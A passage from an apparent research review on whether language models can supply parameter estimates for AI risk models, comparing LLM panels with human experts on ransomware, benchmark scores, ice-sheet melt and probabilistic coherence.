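The third study that Lorenz and Fritz reproduced is about sea level rather than AI. In 2019, Bamber and colleagues asked 22 specialists how much the ice sheets of Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica would add to sea level by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. The specialists considered a low warming path that levels off at 2°C and a high one that reaches 5°C. Lorenz and Fritz had usable answers from 14 of the 22 specialists.

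For 2050 on the high path, the human median was 120 millimetres and both models' medians were about 65, almost 50% lower. Lorenz and Fritz describe the models as close to the experts at short horizons, which is fair if the gap is measured in millimetres rather than as a proportion. For 2300, GPT-5.1's median was still about half the human median. Opus 4.1's was no longer below the human median, and was 2.6 times GPT-5.1's. As with ransomware, GPT-5.1's estimates stayed low while Opus 4.1's rose more steeply as the questions moved further from what has been observed.

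The human estimates have better support here than in the cyber studies, because Bamber and colleagues tested their experts on questions with known answers and gave more weight to those who did well. SaferAI did not test its cybersecurity experts this way. For 2050 on the high path, the weighted median was close to the unweighted one, so giving more weight to the experts who tested best did not lower the estimate towards those of the models.

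Rerunning GPT-5.1 with newer observations moved its estimates further from the specialists'. The added measurements covered 2018 to 2023 for Greenland and 2018 to 2020 for Antarctica, and were close to the 2000 to 2010 trend. Greenland, for instance, had contributed 0.1 ± 0.6 millimetres more than that trend implied. GPT-5.1's median for 2300 on the high path fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres.

It makes sense to lower the estimate if the ice has not clearly begun to melt faster. Lowering it by a fifth is harder to defend, because the estimate is for almost three centuries ahead and the new data cover only a few years, with an error larger than the effect itself. Lorenz and Fritz wanted to show that a panel of language models can take new evidence into account, and they do not claim that the size of the change is right. The human specialists might also have lowered their estimates if they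 had seen these measurements, so a larger gap from their 2019 answers does not mean that the new estimates are worse.

### Experts as a standard

A large disagreement between a model and the experts shows that at least one of them is wrong, though not which. For ransomware, Opus 4.1 estimated 157,500 attempts and the experts estimated 12,000, a difference of a factor of 13. At least one of these estimates must be off by a factor of about 3.6 or more, because two estimates closer to the true number than that would differ by less than a factor of 13 (3.6 × 3.6 ≈ 13). Agreement shows less, because both estimates may be wrong in the same direction.

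The models and the human experts are likely to share some errors, because they worked from the same worksheets and baselines, and because people who follow cybercrime read many of the public reports that language models learn from. For example, SaferAI's range for the baseline number of ransomware groups went up to 40. If the real number was 40, both GPT-5.1 and the typical human expert predicted fewer groups with the best AI than already existed without it. A human expert who has investigated unpublished attacks is much more likely to notice such a mistake than a model that knows only public sources.

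The human panels also made mistakes. In the ransomware study, one expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering it, and another gave identical answers for every capability level of a parameter. Murray and colleagues also tested whether experts who were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they would if they knew their view was unusual. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. The panel had only nine people and was not designed to be representative of the profession, so a different nine could have given noticeably different counts.

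Experts can still be a useful standard despite these problems. Murray and colleagues argue that language models only need to match human experts because the models are much faster and cheaper. This is a good argument where the realistic alternative is a human panel, and the results for probability parameters give it some support. It does not help with counts, because an analyst would first have to decide whether the models should match the median expert or the mean, and neither model matched the mean.

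Agreement on individual parameters also does not test the risk model itself. In a comment on SaferAI's online summary of its project, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a critic argues that experts who agree on each step but disagree on the total damage must disagree about how to model the attack. Using only the steps they agree on would then hide that disagreement inside a model the organisers chose. One of SaferAI's researchers replies that experts who answer a broad question may be imagining quite different attacks, and that narrow questions remove this confusion.

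Both points seem right, but the critic's matters more for judging language models. SaferAI's models leave out, for example, that defenders will spend more on security if their losses rise sharply. Even if a language model matched the experts on all ten parameters, the estimate of total damage would still not account for this. SaferAI would like to ask experts both kinds of question and use the answers about total damage to correct the detailed models, but it has lacked the time and money.

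*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* surveyed another panel of experts, who directly estimated the total annual damage from worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves. Their median estimate rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars, when they assumed that AI systems with the relevant capability were widely available. The paper describes its sample as small and its evidence as fragmentary. Researchers could still ask a language model the same question and also have it fill in a detailed model of worm attacks, then check whether the two totals agree with each other and with the experts' estimate.

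## Are the estimates accurate where the truth can be checked?

Human experts may be wrong too, so a stricter test is to ask language models for quantities that someone has already measured. Researchers have done this with benchmark scores, published Bayesian networks, regression problems and population statistics. The models are quite accurate when the prompt contains many closely related figures, but less reliable when they have to supply a magnitude from memory. Estimating parameters for a risk model is closer to the second task.

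### Measures of accuracy

*Mean absolute error* is the average distance between the estimates and the true values. If an estimator gives 30%, 50% and 20% for rates that are really 25%, 60% and 20%, the errors are 5, 10 and 0 percentage points, and their mean is 5.

*Expected calibration error* measures how far stated probabilities are from observed frequencies. The analyst sorts the estimates into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, finds the gap between the average estimate and the share of successes in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. Suppose an estimator gives 100 tasks a 20% chance of success and 26 succeed, and gives another 300 tasks a 70% chance and 204 (68%) succeed. The gaps are 6 and 2 points, so the calibration error is (100 × 6 + 300 × 2)/400, or 3 points. The error can be low even when individual estimates are poor. For example, if an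 estimator gives two AI systems a 20% success rate on the same number of tasks, and they solve 10% and 30%, the calibration error is zero although both estimates are off by 10 points.

The *Brier score* is the squared-difference score common in forecasting, averaged over many cases. If an estimator gives the probability *q̂* to a set of tasks and a share *q* of them succeed, the score is

*q(1 − q) + (q̂ − q)²*

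When half the tasks succeed, a correct estimate of 50% scores 0.25 and an estimate of 60% scores 0.26. The 0.25 in both scores depends only on how unpredictable the tasks are, so a low score may just mean that the outcomes were easy to predict.

These measures only lightly penalize mistaking one small probability for another. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time and the estimate is 3%, the absolute error is only 2 percentage points and the Brier score rises from 0.0099 to 0.0103, but in a risk model the same error triples the expected damage.

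### Predicting a hidden benchmark score

Lorenz and Fritz tested their simulated panels on the published results of AI agents, which are language models equipped with software for running commands and using tools. Besides Cybench and BountyBench, they used CyberGym, where agents must write programs that demonstrate 1,507 software vulnerabilities. The researchers hid one agent's score and showed five personas the scores and descriptions of the other agents. Each persona estimated the hidden score once, and the panel's estimate was the mean of the five. The researchers repeated this for all 20 agents on Cybench and all 23 on CyberGym. BountyBench has 30 scores because it tests ten agents on detecting, exploiting and patching vulnerabilities.

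The table gives the correlation between the estimates and the true scores, followed by the mean absolute error in percentage points. A correlation of 1 means the estimates rise in a straight line with the true scores, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship.

| | BountyBench | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.97; 5.7 | 0.97; 4.5 | 0.91; 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.95; 6.1 | 0.98; 4.9 | 0.93; 4.9 |
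| GLM-5 | 0.96; 6.3 | 0.97; 4.2 | 0.94; 5.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.96; 5.9 | 0.98; 4.0 | 0.92; 5.8 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 0.94; 7.3 | 0.74; 10.8 | 0.86; 6.0 |
| Error from guessing the mean | 12.3 | 20.0 | 16.7 |

The last three models are open-weight. Llama-4 Maverick, the weakest, is also the only one of the five without extended reasoning.

The expected calibration error of GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 was between 1.6 and 4.1 points. On BountyBench and Cybench, each score is based on only 40 tasks, and Lorenz and Fritz calculated that even a perfectly calibrated panel could show an error of about 4 points by chance. CyberGym has far more tasks, so chance explains at most 0.6 points there. All five models had errors of 2.1 to 4.5 points there, which shows a small but real miscalibration. The two commercial models' Brier scores over all three benchmarks were 0.129 and 0.128. An estimator that gave every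 task the overall success rate, about 20%, would do worse, scoring 0.163.

Guessing the mean is a weak alternative, however, because it does not use the similarities between agents. GPT-4.1 appears on CyberGym four times with different software and always scores between 7.2% and 9.4%, so any three of these scores allow a close estimate of the fourth. On Cybench, Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.1 Opus both score 38%. Lorenz and Fritz do not report how accurate it would be to simply copy the score of the most similar agent.

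Differences between types of task also inflate the correlations on BountyBench. Agents detect between 0 and 12.5% of the vulnerabilities but patch between 25 and 90%, so predicting only the average for each type of task gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type of task, the panels' correlation averages 0.71, which is a better indication of how well they distinguish one agent from another.

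On CyberGym, the estimates deviated most for a hidden agent that had outperformed every agent shown to the panel. Estimates for risk models may have the same problem, because these models often concern AI systems more capable than any that exist.

### Withholding the names

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated the test with less information. In the most limited version, the panel saw only numbers, with no names or descriptions of the agents or the benchmark. The correlation fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on Cybench and from 0.92 to −0.40 on CyberGym. On BountyBench, the correlation within each type of task fell from 0.71 to 0.30. The table of scores contains patterns that a panel can use even without names.

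The negative values can result from hiding the score being guessed, so they do not show that the panels drew the wrong conclusions. Suppose three agents score 10, 20 and 60, and an estimator with no other information guesses the mean of the two scores it can see. Its guesses are 40, 35 and 15. The weakest agent gets the highest guess because hiding a low score raises the mean of the rest. With *n* scores that add up to *S*, the guess for a hidden score *x* is (*S* − *x*)/(*n* − 1). This falls linearly as *x* rises, so the correlation between the guesses and the true scores is exactly −1. Any panel that guesses near the middle of the visible scores will tend to produce a negative correlation.

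Most of the improvement came from revealing the agents' names. Describing the benchmark without naming the agents barely helped. The panels therefore seem to rely mainly on what they know about the relative strength of AI models. That knowledge helps predict a leaderboard, but estimating the success of a ransomware group also requires knowledge of criminals and their victims.

Knowing the models' names doesn't always lead to a good estimate either. In one rationale that Lorenz and Fritz reproduce, a persona ranks GPT-4o below several Claude models but "clearly stronger than o3-mini", and estimates its Cybench score at about 30%. GPT-4o actually scored 12.5%, below o3-mini's 22.5%.

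### Filling in published Bayesian networks

In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) gave language models a task closer to building a risk model. They took 80 Bayesian networks from academic publications in fields such as medicine, engineering and business. They gave the models each network's structure and a description of its quantities, and asked them to fill in every row of the conditional probability tables. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3.

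The measure of error was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For true probabilities *p* and estimates *q*, it is

*D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ)*

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose an event has a 20% chance. An estimate of 30% gives a divergence of 0.04, and an uninformed 50% gives 0.28. An estimate of 1% gives 0.62, even though it is closer to the truth in percentage points than 50% is. The divergence is high when an estimator treats a fairly common event as almost impossible, so it suits risk analysis better than the mean absolute error does.

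All the non-reasoning models beat the strongest baseline, which gave every state of a quantity the same probability, although the advantage was statistically weak for DeepSeek-V3. Random numbers did worse than this baseline, as did estimates from questions with the quantities' names shuffled. The models' next-token probabilities performed worst of all, which supports asking for a written number. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than comparable models without extended reasoning.

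The models failed to beat the baselines on only a few networks, one of which predicts dust explosions in industrial plants. This is a single case, but it resembles an AI risk model more than most of the others do. Some of the tests may measure agreement with another estimate, because the collection that supplied the networks includes probabilities that are artificial or come from expert judgment, as well as probabilities from data. Nafar and colleagues also can't rule out that the models saw the published networks in training.

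The most useful result concerns combining a model's estimates with a little data. Nafar and colleagues treat the estimate as if it were a small number of extra observations:

*pᵢ = (αqᵢ + cᵢ)/(α + Σcⱼ)*

Here *qᵢ* is the model's probability for state *i*, *cᵢ* is the number of times the state occurs in the data, and *α* is the weight of the model's estimate. *α* is 1 divided by the size of the dataset, so with 10 samples it is 0.1. If two of those samples fall under a row of a table, the model's estimate has a weight of 0.1/2.1, or about 5%, in that row. If none do, the row keeps the model's estimate. The method therefore uses the model mainly to fill gaps in the data.

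GPT-4o's estimates combined with three samples were more accurate than GPT-4o alone, 30 samples alone, or the same three samples combined with equal probabilities. The advantage was largest with 3 to 30 samples, and with 10,000 samples the data were most accurate alone. However, the samples came from the same networks that supplied the true answers, so they lacked the gaps and biases of real incident reports.

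Nafar and colleagues therefore also tried nine real datasets, using the networks to sort cases into categories. With ten training examples, adding GPT-4o's estimates raised the average score (where 1 is perfect) from 0.63 to 0.70 with one network design and from 0.69 to 0.72 with a simpler one. Without any training examples, the results could be worse than random guessing. On votes in the US House of Representatives, GPT-4o's tables scored 0.24 with the first design, while random guessing scored 0.52.

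### Language models as a source of priors

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution that expresses what an analyst believes before seeing the data. *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2024) prompts a language model to act as a domain expert and supply priors for the parameters of a prediction model, such as how strongly a symptom indicates a disease. It words the question in many ways and combines the answers. The paper reports better predictions when only a few labelled examples are available, including a large improvement in predicting urinary tract infections in a private dataset, which the language model is unlikely to have seen in training.

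Later results are less favourable. *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics* (Riegler et al., 2025) found no similar improvement in prediction. The models generally gave the correct direction of an effect, for example that more water makes concrete weaker, but were often wrong about its size. *Exploiting LLMs for Automatic Hypothesis Assessment via a Logit-Based Calibrated Prior* (2025) applied a version of the AutoElicit method to 2,096 correlations in real data. The language model gave the same standard deviation, 0.1, in 74% of cases, so its stated uncertainty hardly depended on the question.

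Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, ran the most careful test. They chose 18 outside datasets by a rule fixed in advance and compared the language model's priors with the best standard method, which starts by assuming that no feature has an effect. With 20 data points, the model's priors reduced prediction error by 1.7 to 7.4% on six datasets, made little difference on eight, and increased the error by 8.8 to 57% on four. Two of those four were artificial datasets with misleading descriptions.

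Other tests used questions whose answers could not have been in the training data. On 1,434 New York house sales from May and June 2026, the model's priors reduced the prediction error by 5.8% with 20 sales, but the benefit was gone by 100 sales. In three problems based on formulas from physics and economics, the model gave every relevant effect the right sign and every irrelevant one a value of zero, but it got the sizes of the effects wrong. The average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single answer. Most of these results come from one small, inexpensive model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and stronger models might do better.

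This pattern of errors is a problem for estimating uplift. A model that gets the direction of an effect right can predict that AI will help an attacker gain access to a network, but expected damage depends on how much AI helps.

Zou and Liu also give a formula for when an imperfect prior is worth having. For one effect, in the simplest case where the features are uncorrelated, the prior beats having no prior as long as

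*n(δ² − 2τ²) ≤ σ²*

where *n* is the number of data points, *δ* is the error in the prior's best guess, *τ* is the standard deviation of the prior and *σ* is that of the noise in the data. If *σ* is 1, *δ* is 0.5 and *τ* is 0.2, the prior helps with up to five data points and does harm from the sixth. A more cautious prior, with *τ* at 0.4, would help however much data arrived, because 2*τ²* would exceed *δ²*.

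The comparison assumes some data are available. For an uplift there are often none, so the prior goes into the simulation uncorrected, and nobody can calculate *δ* to find out how wrong the prior is.

### Population statistics from memory

Two studies asked models for numbers without supplying data. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 178 statistics calculated from public datasets, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The researchers combined the conditions at random so that the answers were unlikely to appear in print. On average, a model's estimate was about as accurate as one based on five observations from the population. For health statistics, OpenAI's o4-mini beat a sample of five people 74% of the time and a sample of 30 people 38% of the time. For job statistics such as salaries, the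 figures were 37% and 9%.

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models to estimate 400 statistics about personality, health and jobs. The median error was about 23% of the true value for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16 to 21% for Gemini 3 Pro. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that SaferAI used in its cyber report, it was 80 to 89%. SaferAI's prompts supplied a baseline for each parameter, so its estimates may be much more accurate. But one model's accuracy is weak evidence of another's, even when both come from the same developer and generation.

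More reasoning did not consistently improve the estimates. Hobor and colleagues tested web search in a smaller experiment, where it made two of the more accurate models worse.

The errors also have no consistent direction that an analyst could correct for. On questions about how common health conditions are, the models' median answer was 18%, while the true median was 40%. In *OpenEstimate*, every family of models tended to overestimate. The two studies used different models and questions, so their results do not contradict each other, but a correction factor based on one set of questions could make the answers to another set less accurate.

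### From leaderboards to attackers

The panels of Lorenz and Fritz pass the hidden-score test. To conclude that they are also accurate about attackers, we must assume that both tasks depend on the same knowledge and skill, and there are several reasons to doubt that.

A panel predicting a Cybench score is given 19 other scores on the same benchmark, while a panel estimating a risk parameter is usually given only one baseline and a description of a benchmark task. The two situations would be comparable if the second panel also had measured success rates for 19 AI systems against defended companies, but analysts with that data would hardly need the estimate.

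Benchmark tasks also differ from real attacks. A benchmark gives every agent the same fixed exercises. Outside the benchmark, companies change their defences and may interrupt an attack halfway through, while criminals choose their victims and give up on difficult ones. An estimator can rank AI agents perfectly by their benchmark performance without knowing anything about this behaviour.

All the hidden scores are percentages, so the test does not cover count parameters, on which GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 disagreed most. The closest evidence comes from questions in *OpenEstimate* about company finance, such as the total funding a company has raised. Like counts, these amounts have no upper limit. o4-mini's estimates on these questions were more accurate than estimates based on a sample of five companies about half the time.

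Accuracy on checkable questions probably also overstates accuracy on the parameters that matter. An estimate can be checked only if somebody has measured the quantity, and people write about what they measure. No one has measured most uplift parameters. Hobor and colleagues found that the models' estimates beat a flat guess of 50% on 89% of the personality questions but on only 61% of those from an American health survey, and they attribute the difference to how commonly people discuss each topic.

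Risk analysts also use test questions to decide how far to trust human experts' estimates that can't yet be checked. Bamber and colleagues, for example, did this with ice-sheet specialists' estimates for the year 2300. It would therefore be unreasonable to require direct proof of accuracy only for language models. But test questions are most informative when they require the same expertise as the real ones, and leaderboard questions mainly test knowledge of AI models.

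Researchers could test language models on questions closer to those in AI risk models. In SaferAI's worksheet for the ransomware study, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000 on average. Researchers could hide baseline figures like these, ask a language model to estimate them from the rest of the worksheet, and make the test harder by using incident data from after the model's training. This would test estimates of counts and sums of money as well as probabilities, but not estimates of uplift. To test those, researchers would have to run experiments in which people attempt the same step of an attack with and without an AI system, and have the language model predict the results before they are published.

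## Do the answers depend on the wording, and do they fit together?

The wording of a question can change a language model's estimate by a factor of three. A model's estimates from separate conversations can also contradict each other, and a risk model that combines contradictory estimates relies on assumptions that cannot all be true. The best language models of 2026 rarely contradict themselves on small probability problems. But consistent answers can still be wrong, because a model can misinterpret a whole set of questions in the same way.

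### One question with two readings

Participants also estimate the average ransom in SaferAI's ransomware worksheet, which has a 30% payment rate and a $550,000 average payment. "Average ransom" could mean the average among victims who pay ($550,000) or the average over all successful attacks, including those that earn nothing (0.3 × $550,000 = $165,000). The human experts started from $550,000, as intended, but Lorenz and Fritz found that most of their simulated panelists started from $165,000. The table shows the first-round estimates at the lowest capability level, in thousands of dollars, before and after Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question.

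| Panelist | GPT-5.1, original | GPT-5.1, reworded | Opus 4.1, original | Opus 4.1, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive specialist | 560 | 550 | 575 | 565 |
| Malware analyst | 180 | 575 | 175 | 575 |
| AI security researcher | 180 | 550 | 180 | 580 |
| Threat intelligence analyst | 171 | 575 | 170 | 575 |
| Compliance officer | 180 | 575 | 170 | 560 |

The new wording made clear that the amount was conditional on payment, and all ten estimates then came within 6% of $550,000.

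The original mistake is understandable, since the average over all successful attacks is $165,000 if 70% of victims pay nothing. But one GPT-5.1 panelist took the 30% payment rate from step 8 of the worksheet. If the risk model already multiplies by that step, starting from $165,000 applies the rate twice and lowers the expected ransom to $49,500.

Lorenz and Fritz noticed the misreading because both panels' estimates with AI were below the baseline without AI. It was much harder to see at the highest capability level, where Opus 4.1's first-round median was $575,000, not far from the human experts' $750,000. The two medians were that close only because Opus's panelists had more than tripled a starting value that the misreading had made too low. With the reworded question, Opus's median was $1 million.

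The second round made Opus 4.1's answers worse. The mediator reported a minimum of $170,000, a mean of $254,000 and a maximum of $575,000, and added that one expert was notably higher. This was the defensive specialist, the only panelist that had read the question as intended. It lowered its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000, writing that "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom." GPT-5.1's defensive specialist was in the same position but kept its estimate, and suggested that the others had confused the size of the ransom with the probability of payment.

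A Delphi study should let a panelist who notices something the others missed persuade them. Here the majority persuaded the one panelist who had understood the question, and the panel looked more united afterwards. Even before that, the first-round mean of $254,000 was not an estimate for either version of the question.

### What the written reasons leave out

The mediator could not have explained the disagreement to the Opus 4.1 panel, because the panelists did not mention its cause in their written reasons. They wrote about "modest increases" and slightly better identification of valuable data. The starting value of $165,000 appears only in their reasoning traces, the text a model produces before its final answer. GPT-5.1's panelists included the calculation in their written reasons, which may have helped its defensive specialist recognise the problem.

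One of the main attractions of LLM estimators is that a reviewer can inspect their written reasons. But in the 1,862 rationales that Lorenz and Fritz examined, the kinds of argument used explained only about 2% more of the variation in the estimates.

The reasoning may still affect the estimates. The language model that labelled the rationales recorded whether a panelist mentioned a limit on what AI can do for attackers, but not how high the panelist thought it was.

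The labels show that a thorough-looking rationale is poor evidence of a good estimate. GPT-5.1 named a technical limit in about 80% of its rationales and Opus 4.1 in 62%, compared with 25% for the human experts. GPT-5.1 also wrote about three times as much as the experts. Both models cited the panel's average or the feedback in about half of their rationales. The experts did so in fewer than 1%, though their estimates also moved towards the average in the second round. To find out how a panelist reached an estimate, a reviewer should therefore ask it for its starting value and each adjustment, and read the reasoning traces if they are available.

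### Rewording without a change of meaning

Lorenz and Fritz's new question was clearer than the old one, so a different answer was appropriate. Estimates should be the same when two questions mean the same thing, but they sometimes differ. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested equivalent versions of a prompt for annotating data. Rearranging the clauses shifted the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with the other versions. Replacing words with synonyms shifted them by only 3 points, which could have been due to chance. Annotating data is different from estimating a risk, so these figures are mainly a reason to test small changes to a prompt.

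*Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), which comes closer to risk estimation, measured how far language models revise a probability after reading a sentence that strengthens or weakens a claim. One model, Qwen3, revised its estimates by 18.6 points on average. Presenting the new information as fact rather than as someone's report made a difference of only 2.0 points, while asking for several estimates instead of one direct answer made a difference of 7.9 points. Anyone comparing two simulated panels should therefore check that both were asked to answer in the same format.

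### Estimates that fall as AI improves

In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues also found that, for some parameters, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a lower uplift when the hypothetical AI system could solve a harder task. These estimates are inconsistent, because the prompt states that the system can also solve all the easier tasks, and attackers don't have to use abilities that don't help them. The total risk based on the human experts' answers rises steadily with the capability level, while the total based on Claude's answers goes up and down.

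Murray and colleagues suggest that Claude may have judged how relevant the named task was to the attack step, rather than what the system could do overall. For example, a hard cryptography puzzle may seem less useful to a ransomware group than an easier exercise in breaking into a website. They also suggest that Claude's judgment of difficulty may have been more accurate than their ranking. But a flawed ranking would not justify a lower estimate, because the set of tasks the system can solve still grows at every level.

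Chance could also explain some of the reversals, since each persona gave only one answer per level. Suppose a persona's typical answers for two neighbouring levels differ by 2 percentage points, and each answer varies randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points. The persona would then put the two levels in the wrong order about one time in three. Averaging the answers of five such personas would reduce this to about one time in seven.

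Claude also saw only one level at a time, whereas the human experts, and apparently Lorenz and Fritz's panelists, could compare several. In the ransom case, all 20 sets of first-round estimates, from both models and both wordings, rise at every level, but eight of them start from the wrong amount, near $165,000.

### Probabilities that contradict each other

Probabilities have to satisfy other constraints too, and a set of probabilities that satisfies all of them is *coherent*. Suppose a language model estimates that 40% of small companies have an unpatched server (A). It also estimates that attackers get into (B) 50% of the companies with such a server and 10% of the others. These answers imply that attackers get into 26% of all companies:

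*P(B) = P(A) × P(B|A) + P(not A) × P(B|not A) = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26*

If the model gives 40% when asked about all companies directly, its four answers cannot all be correct. The direct answer would fit only if 75% of companies had an unpatched server, or if one of the two success rates were higher. In SaferAI's method, nobody asks for the overall probability directly, so such a contradiction would go unnoticed. The estimated damage would then depend on how the analyst happened to divide up the attack.

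In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested ten constraints of this kind on questions about future events. They asked each question separately and counted a failure when the answers were at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of the tests with an event and its opposite, 56% of those with two wordings of the same question, and 47% of those with the formula above. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) likewise concluded that the models of the time lacked coherent probabilistic beliefs.

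Newer models do better. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven of them on the formula above. A typical problem describes several news sources, their track records and their current reports, and asks whether a factory will close. In separate conversations, the model estimates the probability of closure, the probability that a certain source is careful, and the probability of closure if the source is careful or careless. Potash measures the gap between the direct answer and the answer implied by the parts in log-odds:

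*r = ln[p/(1 − p)] − ln[d/(1 − d)]*

Here *p* is the direct answer and *d* is the implied one. In the unpatched servers example, where *p* = 0.40 and *d* = 0.26, the gap is 0.64.

Potash also asked some of the questions in three wordings, such as "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". This separates gaps that depend on the wording from gaps that persist across wordings. The persistent gap in the table gives extra weight to large contradictions, so it can exceed the average gap.

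| | Average gap | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

For the two most coherent models, the average gap is less than 2 percentage points. These two models also reasoned the least, and when a different wording led a model to reason for longer, its answers were no more coherent. The estimates of the persistent gaps are uncertain because they come from only 83 cases. For instance, Opus 5.5's true value could be as high as 0.14.

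The gaps were close to zero on simple problems that stated every probability. They were largest on problems that described probabilities only in words, such as "usually", and asked about several linked claims. On these, the average gap was 0.80 for Haiku 5.5, 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash (the same as in the server example) and only 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Estimating the parameters of a risk model is more like these harder problems, because the prompts mostly describe attackers, defences and benchmark tasks in words.

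Potash's results are also relevant to SaferAI's decision to ask many small questions. Splitting a question did not usually make the answer more accurate. The result implied by a model's answers to the parts was closer to the truth than its direct answer in only 39 to 49% of cases, depending on the model. But Potash's problems are short, and the prompt contains all the evidence. Estimating the annual damage from ransomware directly is much harder, so smaller questions might still help there.

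One type of problem in the test resembles the question of uplift. If skilled criminals are the first to use AI, groups with AI will succeed more often than groups without it, even if AI doesn't help them. An analyst needs to know what would happen if the same groups received AI. Potash posed five problems with this structure, such as how a battery's charging speed affects its life. Five of the seven models gave answers that were almost exactly consistent with one another. DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM 5.3 each made one mistake, reporting the observed success rate instead of the effect of a change. DeepSeek answered 67% where the correct figure was 60.5%.

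### Bets against a language model

Another way to measure incoherence is to treat a model's probabilities as prices for bets. If the probabilities contradict each other, someone can combine bets to profit whatever happens, using a set of bets that philosophers call a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about the next day's returns on shares. In one case, a model gave a 40% chance that the return would fall in one range and a 38.33% chance for the next range. It gave 81.67% for the two ranges together, although the separate probabilities add up to 78.33%. Someone who bets on each range separately and against the combined range gains about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

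The guaranteed profit also shows how far the answers are from being coherent. Here, moving each of the three probabilities by 1.1 percentage points would remove the contradiction. On average, answers from the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, needed corrections of at most 0.2 points each, while those from the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, needed up to 20 points.

Andrews and Sarkar then added irrelevant remarks to the prompts for GPT-OSS-120B. Its answers became less coherent when the person asking mentioned having had coffee that morning or having a phone battery at 70%. They became even less coherent when the person said they felt optimistic, or that they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of 70%. Some remarks raised the incoherence about tenfold, which for this model is still only about 2 percentage points, but a less coherent model might be affected more. Prompts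 for risk models contain plenty of incidental detail, so an analyst could remove some of it and see whether the estimate changes.

### Making the answers consistent

The simplest remedy is to ask each question in several wordings and average the answers. This is affordable, since each estimate costs a few cents. It should help most with a model like GLM 5.3, whose contradictions mostly change with the wording, and less with Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose contradictions persist across wordings. Repeating the same prompt may achieve little, since GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95% of Andrews and Sarkar's questions.

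Averaging the answers is a bad idea when the model interprets the wordings differently, because the average of $165,000 and $550,000 is not a useful estimate for either interpretation. If the answers fall into two separate groups, the analyst should find out why and rewrite the question.

A second option is to ask related questions together. When GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions about a share in one prompt, its incoherence almost disappeared. But in a shared conversation, an early mistake can affect every later answer. Consistency also becomes a weaker test, because the model can adjust each answer to match the previous ones. One solution is to ask the questions separately to look for contradictions, then together to get the final values.

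An analyst can also correct the answers mathematically. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks a model logically related questions and adjusts its answers to remove contradictions. This made GPT-4o-mini more consistent on the constraints the system enforced, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other constraints or the accuracy of its forecasts. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) applies similar constraints to a model's internal representations of events instead of its written answers. It recovers coherent probabilities, which suggests that some information is lost when the model writes its answer. The method requires access to the model's internals.

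The constraints also don't determine which answer to change. In the server example, an analyst could make the answers consistent by either lowering the direct answer from 40% to 26% or raising the success rate against companies with an unpatched server from 50% to 85%. No general rule settles the choice. When Potash found a gap of more than 0.5, the answer implied by the parts was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but in only 28% for Haiku 5.5.

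### Consistent but wrong

Inconsistency is still a useful sign that estimates may be inaccurate. In Potash's test, the average error of direct answers with a gap above 0.5 was two to five times that of those with a gap of 0.1 or less. Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters were generally more accurate, although this depended on the test. On questions from forecasting websites, the correlation between a forecaster's error and its inconsistency about conditional probabilities was 0.92. For inconsistency between an event and its opposite, it was 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on questions made from news articles.

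The absence of contradictions is much weaker evidence. A forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance is always consistent about an event and its opposite, and about two wordings of the same question. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%, and whose forecasts are coherent but almost certainly wrong.

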